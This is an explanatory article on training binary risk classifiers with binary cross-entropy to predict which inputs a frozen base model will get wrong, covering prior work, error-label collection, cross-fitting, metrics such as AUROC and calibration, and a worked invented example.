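# Training a binary risk classifier with binary cross-entropy to predict which samples a model will get wrong

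## What a risk classifier is and how its scores are read

A risk classifier is a machine-learning model that predicts whether another model, called the base model, will make a mistake. The base model does the main task, such as naming the object in a photograph or translating a sentence. The risk classifier takes the same input, sometimes with the base model's output or internal activity, and returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the base model's answer is wrong. People can use this score to decide which answers to accept and which to hand to a person or a slower system.

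To build a risk classifier, a developer starts with a trained base model, which stays fixed. The developer runs it on held-out data (labelled samples that the base model did not train on) and compares each answer with the correct one. A wrong answer gets the error label 1 and a right answer gets 0. The risk classifier then learns to predict the error label. For each sample, its training loss, binary cross-entropy (BCE), is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the actual error label.

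The last layer of the risk classifier produces a real number z, the logit, and the sigmoid function turns it into the risk value r:

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), or, the other way round, z = ln(r / (1 − r)).

The logit is the log-odds of an error. A logit of 0 corresponds to a risk value r of 0.5, and each increase of 1 in the logit multiplies the odds of an error by e, about 2.7. The sigmoid only keeps r between 0 and 1, while the loss pushes r towards the real frequency of errors.

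The risk classifier has no standard name in the literature. Other names include meta-model, confidence network, oracle, introspection model and correctness probe. Many papers label right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, so their model predicts the probability of correctness, p = 1 − r, and its logit is the risk logit with the opposite sign.

### Why a second model can help

Most neural classifiers come with a confidence score. The softmax function exponentiates each class's score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials over all classes, giving probabilities that add up to 1. The highest of these is the softmax confidence. It requires no extra training, so a risk classifier is worth training only if it predicts the model's errors better than the softmax confidence does.

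A risk classifier has room to improve on softmax confidence, which can be high on wrong answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured the average softmax confidence of image classifiers on the test images they got wrong. It was 86% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 80% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in 10 classes) and 66% on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photograph in 100 classes). On random noise, which has no right answer, the digit classifier's confidence averaged 91%. They attribute the problem partly to softmax's use of the exponential function, which means a small increase in one class score can change the probabilities substantially. But wrong answers still tended to have lower confidence than right ones, so the score is useful for ranking answers even where it is misleading as a probability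 of being correct.

A second model may be able to predict a base model's mistakes even though the base model did not learn to avoid them. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2016) predict a vision system's failures from the input image alone, and they consider the objection that the system could have learned to avoid any mistakes a second model can predict. They answer that the two models may use different information. For example, a system that labels small patches of an image may never use the layout of the whole scene, and adding it to that system may be hard. Also, when there are very many possible answers, knowing that one is wrong barely helps to find the right one. Finally, ordinary training rewards correct labels on the training images but does not explicitly make confidence reflect the likelihood of failure.

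The point about the number of answers no longer applies when the base model chooses between only two classes. A trustworthy risk value above 0.5 would then be a reason to give the opposite answer, and a well-trained base model should leave few such cases. Zhang and colleagues concede something similar, saying that the second model in a two-class system may only identify inputs on which nobody should trust the answer, such as a grey-scale photograph shown to a detector of the colour red.

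### Early work

This approach is older than deep learning. Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, describe it as common in speech recognition but almost unknown in the rest of language processing. Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, credit them with the first such study for statistical machine translation. Gandrabur and Foster's base models suggested the next one to four words to a translator who was typing. Small neural networks then estimated the probability that a suggestion was correct, using the base model's own probability and features of the source sentence and the translation search. They trained these networks with negative log-likelihood, which for two outcomes is binary cross-entropy.

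The second model helped most where the base model's probabilities were poor to begin with. Gandrabur and Foster measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. For the weakest of three base models, a network with 20 hidden units raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87. For the two better base models, the AUROC stayed at about 0.86, and a network without a hidden layer did worse than the base model's own probability.

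In the same year, researchers at a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University studied the problem for whole sentences as well as words, using neural networks and a naive Bayes classifier. Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) published the study, which used Chinese-to-English data, as *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*. They proposed several definitions of a correct translation, since it is not obvious when a translation counts as correct. The choice of definition matters. Quirk (2004), in *Training a Sentence-Level Machine Translation Confidence Measure*, got better results from 350 sentences graded by people than from 15,000 graded automatically.

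Robot vision researchers reached the same idea through work on safety. Zhang and colleagues, in work first presented in 2014, tested it on tasks such as dividing an image into labelled regions. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) put a failure predictor on a small drone that flew through dense forest with one forward camera. A high score triggered emergency manoeuvres, and with the predictor the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average without crashing. The learned score also identified bad frames better than the vision system's own uncertainty about depth did. Both groups used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

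Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) used a method closer to the one described here in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*. They froze an object detector, labelled a video frame as a failure when its detection score fell below a threshold, and trained a binary classifier on the detector's internal features with binary cross-entropy. On one driving dataset, with the smaller of two detectors, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the detector's mean confidence.

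### Reading the scores on an invented example

The figures in the following table are invented. A base model answered 10,000 held-out inputs and got 700 wrong, an error rate of 7%. A risk classifier trained on other samples then gave each input one of five risk values. A real classifier would give nearly every input a different value, but using only five keeps the arithmetic short.

| Risk value | Logit | Inputs | Errors | Right answers |
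|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 6,000 | 60 | 5,940 |
| 0.05 | −2.94 | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |
| 0.15 | −1.73 | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | 700 | 210 | 490 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 700 | 9,300 |

A user can reject every input at or above some risk value and accept the base model's answer on the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Rejecting the top two bands leaves 9,000 inputs with 310 errors, so coverage is 90% and selective risk is 3.4%, about half the original error rate. It also rejects 610 correct answers along with the 390 wrong ones.

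| Reject from | Coverage | Errors left | Selective risk | Errors caught | Errors among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100% | 700 | 7.0% | 0% | – |
| 0.60 | 97% | 520 | 5.4% | 26% | 60% |
| 0.30 | 90% | 310 | 3.4% | 56% | 39% |
| 0.15 | 80% | 160 | 2.0% | 77% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 60 | 1.0% | 91% | 16% |

Each row describes one cut-off, while AUROC summarizes the ranking without choosing one. AUROC is the share of pairs of one error and one right answer in which the error has the higher risk value, with a tie counting as half. The 700 errors and 9,300 right answers form 6,510,000 pairs. Each error in the 0.60 band outranks the 9,180 right answers in lower bands and ties with the 120 in its own, for a count of 9,240. The band has 180 errors, so it contributes 1,663,200. Going down the table, the other bands contribute 1,876,350, 1,239,750, 689,000 and 178,200. The total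 is 5,646,500, and dividing by the number of pairs gives an AUROC of about 0.867.

A score that ranks samples at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Whether 0.867 is good depends on what the base model's own confidence achieves on the same inputs. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, softmax confidence alone reached 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100.

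AUROC can look comfortable when errors are rare, because it takes no account of how many right answers there are for each wrong one. The area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the positive class, AUPR-Error, does take account of it. Recall is the share of all errors that a cut-off catches, and precision is the share of errors among the rejected inputs; these are the last two columns of the table above. One common way to compute the area is to multiply the recall that each band adds by the precision at that point, and sum:

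0.257 × 0.60 + 0.300 × 0.39 + 0.214 × 0.27 + 0.143 × 0.16 + 0.086 × 0.07 ≈ 0.36.

The last term covers the lowest band, where rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.07. That is also the chance level, since a random ranking has a precision equal to the error rate at every cut-off. An AUPR-Error is hard to interpret without its chance level. Hendrycks and Gimpel report 0.48 on MNIST and 0.62 on CIFAR-100, although the MNIST ranking had a much higher AUROC. The MNIST classifier got only 1.7% of the test images wrong and the CIFAR-100 classifier about 21%, so the chance level is far higher on CIFAR-100.

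Both areas depend only on the order of the risk values. Calibration is how closely those values match observed error rates. The invented risk classifier is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 210 of the 700 inputs at 0.30 are errors and the other bands match too. Halving every risk value would leave the AUROC at 0.867 but ruin the calibration, because the model would get 30% of the inputs marked 0.15 wrong. A risk classifier that gave every input 0.07 would be calibrated on average but useless for sorting, with an AUROC of 0.5.

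In the same table, confidence, taken as one minus the risk value, averages about 72% over the 700 errors, even though the score is exactly calibrated. When a base model is mostly right, many of its errors fall among inputs that deserve high confidence. The 86% average confidence that Hendrycks and Gimpel found on wrong digits therefore shows that a single confident answer can be wrong, but it does not by itself show that the confidences are too high. The 91% they found on random noise is harder to explain this way.

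The cut-off for a calibrated score should depend on how harmful missed errors and needless flags are. A cut-off of 0.5, above which an error is more likely than a right answer, misclassifies the fewest samples, but that count treats both mistakes as equally bad, and in most uses they are not. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 flags only the top band and catches 180 of the 700 errors. It misclassifies 640 samples (520 missed errors and 120 needless flags), compared with 920 for a cut-off of 0.30. A rule that never flags anything misclassifies only 700, an accuracy of 93%, but catches no errors.

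Papers have set the threshold in different ways. Daftry and colleagues used 0.5 in all their experiments, but their score came from a regression on the share of flight paths that the vision system judged correctly, so 0.5 did not mean an even chance of a crash. Ueffing and Ney tuned their threshold on a separate development set. When the base model is accurate, a fixed threshold of 0.5 may flag no inputs. Without its top band, the invented table would still hold 9,700 inputs and 520 errors, but no risk value would exceed 0.30. A threshold of 0.5 would then flag none of the inputs, while rejecting the 700 inputs at 0.30 would remove 210 of the 520 errors.

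## Collecting error labels and choosing the inputs

Error labels are easy to make wherever labelled data exists, because a program can check the base model's answers. But an accurate base model makes few errors, and the choice of data affects both how many there are and how closely they resemble the errors the model will make once deployed.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the base model, along with everything else that affects its answers, such as the resizing of images.
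2. Run it on labelled samples, and store each answer together with whatever the risk classifier will see.
3. Give each answer its error label.
4. Split the samples into one part for training the risk classifier, one for calibrating its values and choosing a cut-off, and one for testing it.

In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) label image classifiers' answers in this way, using images held out of the base model's training data. They record 1 for a right answer and train with binary cross-entropy, so their second model's output is 1 − r. For tasks where errors vary in size, they suggest using the absolute error as the label when the base model predicts a number, and the overlap between predicted and true regions when it segments an image. Because these labels are continuous, they replace binary cross-entropy with mean squared error. A developer who wants to keep binary cross-entropy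 has to choose a threshold at which an answer counts as wrong, as Rahman and colleagues did for video frames.

The three parts must not share samples. A risk classifier fits its own training samples too closely, and a cut-off chosen on the test samples will look better on them than on new samples. When errors are rare, splitting the data leaves few errors in each part, which makes estimates less precise. In the invented table, a cut-off of 0.30 catches 390 of 700 errors, or 56%, with a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. With only 2,000 test inputs and 140 errors, the standard error would be 4.2 points.

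Samples that closely resemble each other belong in the same part of the data split. Daftry and colleagues had 60,000 images from drone flights and kept unbroken stretches of video together when they set 10,000 aside for validation. A random split would have put almost identical neighbouring frames in both the training and validation sets. Keeping the stretches together made the test harder, which they accepted because they thought it was more realistic for a robot.

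### Three sources of error labels

Using the base model's own training data requires no extra labelling and holds no data back from training the base model. However, training has already removed most of the errors. The remaining errors are on samples the model could not fit even when given the answer, and some of these may be mislabelled. The model also gets many of the samples marked 0 right only because it trained on them, and it might get similar new samples wrong. The risk classifier therefore learns to give low risk values to risky inputs.

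Held-out data avoids this problem but leaves less data for training the base model. Cross-fitting avoids both problems by training the base model several times, each time on all but one portion of the data, and labelling the portion left out.

Suppose the developer has 50,000 labelled samples in addition to the 10,000 in the invented table, and the base model is wrong on 0.5% of its training samples and 7% of new samples.

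| Source of error labels | Samples left for the base model | Samples labelled | Errors | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's training data | 50,000 | 50,000 | 250 | 1 |
| 10% held out | 45,000 | 5,000 | 350 | 1 |
| 20% held out | 40,000 | 10,000 | 700 | 1 |
| Cross-fitting with five folds | 50,000 | 50,000 | 3,500 | 6 |

The table leaves out one effect, which is that a base model with less training data usually makes somewhat more errors.

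#### Training data against held-out data

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) compared training the second model, ConfidNet, on the base model's training set with training it on a held-out 10%. The figures are AUPR-Error on test data, in percent.

| Dataset | Base model | Training set | Held-out 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 57.34 | 33.41 |
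| MNIST | small convolutional | 43.94 | 34.22 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | small convolutional | 50.72 | 47.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 49.94 | 48.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 73.68 | 73.85 |
| CamVid (street scenes) | SegNet | 50.28 | 50.15 |

Error labels from the training images worked much better than labels from held-out images on MNIST, but the difference almost disappeared on the harder datasets. Corbière and colleagues attribute this to the number of errors. The MNIST models were more than 97% accurate on both sets, so a held-out tenth of the 60,000 images contains fewer than 180 errors, while the other 54,000 can contain up to 1,620. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 95.56% on the training images and 65.96% on the held-out ones. If 5,000 of the 50,000 images were held out, they yielded about 1,700 errors, compared with about 2,000 from the other 45,000. On CamVid, both sets contain many errors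 because every pixel is a sample.

The CIFAR-100 result suggests that errors on held-out data are at least as useful as errors on training data, since slightly fewer held-out errors worked equally well. The 0.17-point difference is too small to show more than that. On both MNIST models and on SVHN, the version with held-out labels scored below plain softmax confidence, which reached 37.70, 35.05 and 48.18. So a second model trained on too few errors can do worse than softmax confidence alone.

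These experiments do not establish how a shortage of errors affects training with binary cross-entropy. ConfidNet used a squared-error loss to learn the true class probability (TCP), the probability that the base model gave to the correct class. TCP varies even among samples the base model gets right, so those samples provide more information than they would if they were all labeled zero. A shortage of errors may therefore hurt more with binary cross-entropy.

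Corbière and colleagues considered a larger held-out set but rejected it because it would make the base model less accurate. They expected held-out labels to help when the base model has low or middling accuracy. Totakura and Chakraborty had such models because they deliberately trained them to be weak. Their CIFAR-10 model was 64% accurate, so more than a third of its answers were errors. Errors are much harder to collect from a good base model.

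#### Cross-fitting

In cross-fitting, the developer splits the labelled data into K equal folds. For each fold, the developer trains a new copy of the base model on the other folds and runs it on that fold. Every sample then has an answer from a model that did not train on it. The developer then trains the final base model on all the data.

Pugnana and Ruggieri, in *A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification*, use this procedure to choose the confidence threshold below which a classifier should reject an input. They pool the confidences from all the folds to set it. The predictions from the same folds could also supply error labels.

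Cross-fitting with K folds takes roughly K times as long as training one model, although the rounds can run in parallel. With five folds and 20,000 photographs of cats and dogs, it took 5.8 times as long. The extra time matters little for a model that trains in seconds but is prohibitive for a very large network. Cross-fitting is also impossible when the developer cannot retrain the base model, for example because another company supplies it.

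Cross-fitted labels also come from K models that each differ slightly from the one in use. With five folds, each copy trains on only 80% of the data, so it tends to make more mistakes than the final model, and partly different ones. Pugnana and Ruggieri's results suggest that this matters more for some models than for others. With a target coverage of 75%, decision trees on census data had a coverage between 74.5% and 74.7% for every number of folds from 2 to 10. A neural network on the cats and dogs data had a coverage of 90.9% with two folds and 65.8% with ten. Using an ordinary held-out set for the neural network also missed the target, at 82.2%, so the difference between the copies and the final model cannot fully explain the misses.

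Cross-fitted labels are therefore safer for training a risk classifier than for calibrating or testing it. The developer should calibrate and test the classifier on the final base model's answers to held-out samples. These sets can be smaller than the classifier's training set, so holding them out leaves more data for training the base model.

### Errors, odd inputs and high losses

Some systems have the same sigmoid output but learn to recognise something other than errors, such as corrupted inputs or out-of-distribution inputs (kinds of input absent from the base model's training data). Their scores are easy to mistake for risk values.

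Hendrycks and Gimpel built a system of this kind, called the abnormality module. They attached a decoder to a classifier to reconstruct the input, and trained both on ordinary data. They then froze those layers and trained new ones on clean and noised training examples. The new layers ended in a sigmoid that scored how normal the input was, using the quality of the reconstruction. This training did not use labels for whether the classifier's answers were right.

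They tried the module on a network that identifies the speech sound in each short frame of a recording. They trained the module on artificial white, brown and pink noise, then tested it on Chinese speech and on background noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains. It separated these inputs from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.80 for the softmax confidence.

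The noise hardly affected the base model's accuracy, however. Its error rate was 29.69% on the test set and 30.43% on distorted examples. In an equal mix of clean and distorted frames, distorted frames would make up 50.6% of the errors and 49.7% of the right answers. A perfect noise detector would therefore predict errors with an AUROC of 0.504, barely above chance.

Oddness predicts errors better when the base model does perform poorly on odd inputs. For a different speech network in the same paper, background noise more than doubled the distance between the predicted and correct sequences of sounds. The relation between oddness and error depends on the base model, and a detector trained without the base model's errors cannot learn it. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues make the same objection in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* to anomaly detection based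 on the data alone, which would flag the same samples for two base models with quite different weak points.

Some inputs have no right answer, such as a photograph of a street shown to a digit classifier. A developer who wants the risk classifier to flag such inputs can add examples of them to the training data with the label 1. The risk value then estimates the probability that an input is either unanswerable or answered wrongly, and this estimate depends on how many unanswerable examples the developer adds.

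#### Labels based on the base model's loss

Scholz and colleagues also changed the positive class, but to catch errors that the base model makes with high confidence. They labelled a held-out sample positive if the base model's cross-entropy loss on it exceeded a threshold t. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the base model gives the true class. When the answer is wrong, another class has a higher probability, so p is below 0.5 and the loss is above ln 2, about 0.693. Any t below 0.693 therefore makes every error positive, along with any right answer whose loss exceeds t. A right answer can also have a loss above 0.693 if the probability is spread over several classes.

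They tested the method on German traffic signs, with t = 0.005, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with t = 0.1. A sample is then positive when p is below 0.995 for the traffic signs and below 0.905 for Fashion-MNIST. With t = 0.6, which is close to labelling only the errors, the monitoring model did not learn to separate the classes properly. They concluded that t has to be low enough to give enough positives.

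Lowering t gives more positive labels when errors are scarce, but it changes what the output means. Of the 10,000 clothing test images, 3,153 counted as positive, while the base model got only 1,196 wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would output the probability of a high loss, which is much larger than the probability of an error.

The results were mixed:

| Dataset | Method | Errors caught | Inputs rejected |
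|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | monitoring model | 77.9% | 44.7% |
| Traffic signs | softmax threshold of 0.8 | 76.0% | 14.8% |
| Clothing | monitoring model | 82.6% | 37.1% |
| Clothing | softmax threshold of 0.9 | 83.8% | 29.0% |

The monitoring model caught some high-confidence errors, which a softmax threshold necessarily misses. But on traffic signs it rejected three times as many inputs as the threshold to catch about the same share of errors. Part of what it learned also seems to be which classes are difficult. It rejected 889 of the 1,000 coats in the clothing test set, and the base model was 71% accurate on the remaining 111, slightly below its 74% on all coats.

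Scholz and colleagues held out 20% of the traffic-sign training images and 17% of the clothing images, and they acknowledge that the base models might have been more accurate if they had also been trained on these images. Their traffic-sign model had an error rate of 9.5%. They cite a model based on the same architecture with an error rate below 1%, and they attribute its lower rate to an enhanced design and to preprocessing that they had deliberately left out. The monitoring model reduced the remaining errors to 2.1% of all inputs, but only by rejecting almost half of the inputs. In a case like this, improving the base model is a better use of effort than monitoring it.

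### What the risk classifier sees

A risk classifier can use the raw input, the base model's internal features, its outputs, or some combination. The choice determines how much access to the base model the classifier needs and whether the base model has to run first.

#### The raw input

A risk classifier that sees only the raw input works with any base model, including one whose workings are secret. It can also reject an input before the base model runs. If it rejects 10% of inputs, as the cut-off of 0.30 does in the invented table, this saves computation only if the risk classifier uses less than a tenth of the base model's computation per input.

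The drone system of Daftry and colleagues is of this type. Its base model estimated depth from a single camera, and the drone used the depth map to judge which candidate flight paths were free of obstacles. To get labels automatically, they flew a stereo camera pair alongside, judged the same paths using its more reliable depth measurements, and recorded the share of paths on which the two sets of judgements agreed.

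The failure predictor was a convolutional network with two branches. One took a single video frame, and the other took the optical flow, a map of how each part of the image moves between frames. The network merged the branches' outputs into one set of features, and a linear support vector machine computed the score from them. The study had too few images to train the network from scratch, so the frame branch was first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the optical flow branch on videos of human actions.

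They also compared this score with the base model's own uncertainty, measured by the variance of its depth estimates, for two other depth estimation methods. For the least accurate method, the base model's uncertainty was hardly better than chance, while the learned score still worked well. An inaccurate base model may also give poor uncertainty estimates, and a separate network does not depend on them. During flights, the predictor flagged overexposed images, fast rotations and open ground, which was new to it.

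Totakura and Chakraborty also use the raw input, with a separate ResNet-50 image network as the risk classifier. This second network has to learn to interpret images as well as predict errors, and it may have few errors to learn from. Pre-training on other data, as was done for the drone, reduces this problem.

#### Internal features

A risk classifier can use the useful features that the base model has already learned to extract. ConfidNet takes the features from the base model's penultimate layer and passes them through five further layers that end in a sigmoid. Rahman and colleagues' monitor for object detectors, described earlier, also uses internal features. The extra layers add little computation, but the developer needs access to the base model's internals and has to run at least most of the model before getting a risk value.

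The features that best separate the classes may not be the best ones for predicting errors, so Corbière and colleagues add a second stage that fine-tunes a copy of the base model's feature layers to predict confidence. The original layers must stay fixed, because changing them would change the base model's predictions and make the error labels out of date. The second stage raised AUPR-Error from 43.94% to 45.89% on MNIST with the small convolutional network, and from 72.68% to 73.68% on CIFAR-100. These gains are modest, and they require running a second set of feature layers for every input.

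#### Output probabilities and logits

The base model's outputs are the easiest signal to obtain after the answer itself. For a classifier, these are one number per class, either softmax probabilities or logits, the raw scores before softmax. A risk classifier needs the whole list because, if it were given only the highest probability and learned that risk falls as confidence rises, it would rank samples in the same order as softmax confidence and have the same AUROC. With two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so the second adds no information about confidence.

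Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, use class scores to detect errors with a physical cause. Radiation, especially in space, can flip a bit in the memory that stores a network's parameters, and the damaged network may then misclassify an image. In a small demonstration on handwritten digits, they flipped one bit and the network classified a five as a seven. For ordinary sevens, the class six has the lowest score on average. In the faulty answer, six had one of the highest scores and the overall pattern looked more like that of a five, which the highest score alone would not have revealed.

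To make training data, they flipped random bits in five image classifiers and recorded the results, using only images that the intact model classified correctly. Half of the examples were wrong answers caused by a flip, a quarter were right answers despite a flip, and a quarter were right answers from the intact model. They could produce as many faults as they liked, so they avoided the usual shortage of errors. They then trained a small network on the class scores with binary cross-entropy. For the ImageNet classifiers, this network had 1,000 inputs, hidden layers of 250 and 100 units, and a single sigmoid output. It increased the number of parameters by 0.3% to 1.1%.

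The AUROC ranged from 0.962 to 0.993 across the five base models. This is far higher than most AUROCs for predicting ordinary errors, but the task is different. The training data contained none of the intact model's own mistakes, although the ResNet-50 base model gets about 19% of ImageNet images wrong. The results therefore do not show how well the network would predict those mistakes.

The even split between errors and right answers also inflates the precision. For ResNet-50 at a threshold of 0.5, the network caught 92.3% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the right answers, for a precision of 96%. If only 1% of answers were errors, the same rates would give a precision of about 20%, so four out of five alarms would be false. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the parameters and running the model again after an alarm. A false alarm then adds little more than one extra run,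 which many systems could tolerate.

#### Combinations

Different inputs can carry different information about errors. Daftry and colleagues expected that adding the base model's own confidence to their image-based score would improve it in systems that can run the base model first. Totakura and Chakraborty combined their risk classifier with the softmax confidence and found that the combination did slightly better than the classifier alone. However, the combination cannot reject an input before the base model runs.

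A risk classifier that receives the softmax confidence as one of its inputs can still do worse than the softmax confidence alone. It could ignore the other inputs, but it has to learn how much weight to give each input from a limited number of errors, and it can get the weights wrong, as Gandrabur and Foster's network without a hidden layer did.

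## What binary cross-entropy teaches the sigmoid output

Write y for a sample's error label and r for the risk value that the classifier gives it. The binary cross-entropy loss for that sample is

ℓ = −y ln r − (1 − y) ln(1 − r).

For each sample, one of the two terms in binary cross-entropy is always zero. If the base model was wrong (y = 1), the loss is −ln r, and if it was right (y = 0), the loss is −ln(1 − r). At a risk value of r = 0.05, the loss is 3.00 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the base model was wrong and 0.05 nats if it was right. The loss for a batch is the average over its samples.

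*DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) derives the formula from maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The classifier gives the observed label a probability of r if it is 1 and 1 − r if it is 0. If the samples are independent, the joint probability of the labels is the product of these probabilities. The average loss is minus the logarithm of that product, divided by the number of samples. Near-identical samples break the independence assumption. For example, thirty neighbouring video frames with the same mistake count as thirty separate pieces of evidence, although they are closer to one.

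### Why the output estimates a probability

Suppose the base model gets a fraction p of inputs like x wrong, and the risk classifier gives all of them the same risk value r. The expected loss is

L(r) = −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to r is −p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r = p. The second derivative, p/r² + (1 − p)/(1 − r)², is always positive, so this is the only minimum. For example, when p = 0.3, the average loss is 0.683 nats at r = 0.15, 0.611 at r = 0.30 and 0.795 at r = 0.60.

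Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule: no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) lists the logarithmic score, which is binary cross-entropy, as one of the two most popular strictly proper rules. Counting mistakes at a cut-off of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper, because risk values of 0.05 and 0.45 fall on the same side and get the same score. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) credits the logarithmic rule to a 1952 paper by Good.

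At r = p, the loss equals the entropy of an event with probability p, which is 0.611 nats in the example, where p = 0.3. A risk value of 0.15 adds 0.072 nats. The classifier can remove the added 0.072 nats by moving r to p, but it can reduce the entropy only with information that splits the group into riskier and safer inputs.

This derivation uses the expected loss, but training minimises the average loss on a finite set of samples. Most inputs occur only once in that set, with a label of 0 or 1, so the lowest possible training loss comes from memorising the labels. A large network can nearly do this, and its risk values on the training samples are then uninformative about p. To prevent this, the classifier needs enough data for its size. It must also be flexible enough to represent how p varies between inputs. Even then, the result holds only for new inputs from the same distribution as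 the training data. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) derives necessary and sufficient conditions under which minimising a loss on samples yields consistent probability estimates, which approach the true values as data accumulates.

A classifier that is too simple to tell two kinds of input apart predicts the error rate of the mixture for both. The gradient of the loss shows why the average prediction can still be right when the individual predictions are wrong.

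### The gradient with respect to the logit

Substituting the sigmoid for r turns the loss into a function of the logit z:

ℓ = ln(1 + e^z) − yz.

The derivative of ln(1 + e^z) is the sigmoid itself, so

dℓ/dz = r − y.

Gradient descent moves the logit in the direction opposite to the gradient. For a missed error with r = 0.05 and y = 1, the gradient is −0.95, which pushes the logit up strongly. For a false alarm with r = 0.60 and y = 0, the gradient is 0.60, which pushes the logit down. A correct answer with r = 0.05 and y = 0 also pushes the logit down, but only slightly, because its gradient is 0.05.

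The pushes on the logit cancel when the risk value matches the error rate. In the 0.05 band of the invented table, the 100 errors push the logit up by 0.95 each and the 1,900 right answers push it down by 0.05 each, so both totals are 95. The pushes also cancel for the output layer's bias, a constant added to every logit. At the minimum of the training loss, r − y therefore sums to zero over all samples, and the average risk value equals the error rate in the training data, even if the classifier is too simple to match the error rate of each group.

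Software should compute the loss from the logit rather than from r. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 17. For a right answer with z = 20, the first formula then takes the logarithm of zero and returns infinity, although the true loss is 20. The formula in z has a problem of its own, since e^z overflows at about z = 89. An equivalent form avoids both:

ℓ = max(z, 0) − yz + ln(1 + e^(−|z|)).

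Deep-learning libraries provide this loss as a function, called BCEWithLogitsLoss in PyTorch. The function applies the sigmoid internally, so its input must be the logit. Passing it r instead applies the sigmoid twice and confines the final output to between 0.50 and 0.73.

### The loss on the invented example

A classifier that always answers 0.07, the overall error rate, costs 0.254 nats per sample. The five-band scores cost 0.179:

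| Risk value | Loss per error | Loss per right answer | Total from errors | Total from right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 276 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 300 | 97 |
| 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.16 | 285 | 138 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 253 | 175 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 92 | 110 |
| Total | | | 1,205 | 580 |

The total is 1,785 nats over 10,000 samples, or about 0.179 per sample. This average means little without comparing it to 0.254, the loss from predicting the same risk for every sample, because both numbers would be smaller if the base model made fewer errors. A risk classifier with a higher held-out loss than the constant prediction gives worse probabilities than that prediction, whatever its accuracy.

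Unlike AUROC, the loss also reacts to calibration: halving every risk value in the table raises it from 0.179 to 0.196.

### A score for likely failure

The risk value is an abnormality score in one particular sense: it measures how likely this base model is to fail on an input. It does not measure how rare the input is. Bayes' theorem shows the difference. If π is the overall error rate, the ideal risk value satisfies

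r / (1 − r) = π / (1 − π) × (density of x among errors) / (density of x among right answers).

An input's risk value depends only on the ratio of its density among errors to its density among right answers. If one input is a hundred times rarer than another in both groups, the two have the same risk value. An unusual photograph that the base model handles well should therefore get a low score, and a common kind of blurred photograph that it often gets wrong should get a high one.

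The noise detector described earlier recognised odd inputs but would have been nearly useless for predicting errors. A score can also predict errors well but recognise odd inputs poorly. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label the parts of speech in newspaper text. Its softmax confidence separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but it separated newspaper text from weblogs with an AUROC of only 0.61. The weblogs were unusually close in style to the newspaper text, which made the two hard to tell apart.

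In regions with no training samples, both densities in the formula are close to zero and the data does not determine their ratio. The network still outputs a risk value there, but that value depends on how the network extrapolates, so a low value is not evidence that the input resembles the training samples.

#### Ambiguous inputs and avoidable mistakes

A risk value of 0.4 can have different causes. If careful people would label a smudged digit as a four 60% of the time and as a nine 40% of the time, a base model that answers "four" has a 40% chance of disagreeing with the label, and no better model could lower that chance. A base model might also misname 40% of a set of clear photographs of an uncommon dog breed, but a better model could get all of them right.

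For a single input, let q(k) be the probability that its label is k, and let a be the base model's answer. The chance of an error splits into two parts:

p = 1 − q(a) = (1 − max q) + (max q − q(a)).

The first part is the ambiguity of the input, and the second is the extra error from not giving the most likely answer. If the base model calls the smudged digit a nine, its chance of error is 0.6, of which 0.4 is ambiguity and 0.2 is avoidable. Binary cross-entropy cannot separate the two parts, because the training data records only whether the answer matched the label. Mistakes in the labels also raise the score, because the error label is 1 when the base model is right but the reference label is wrong.

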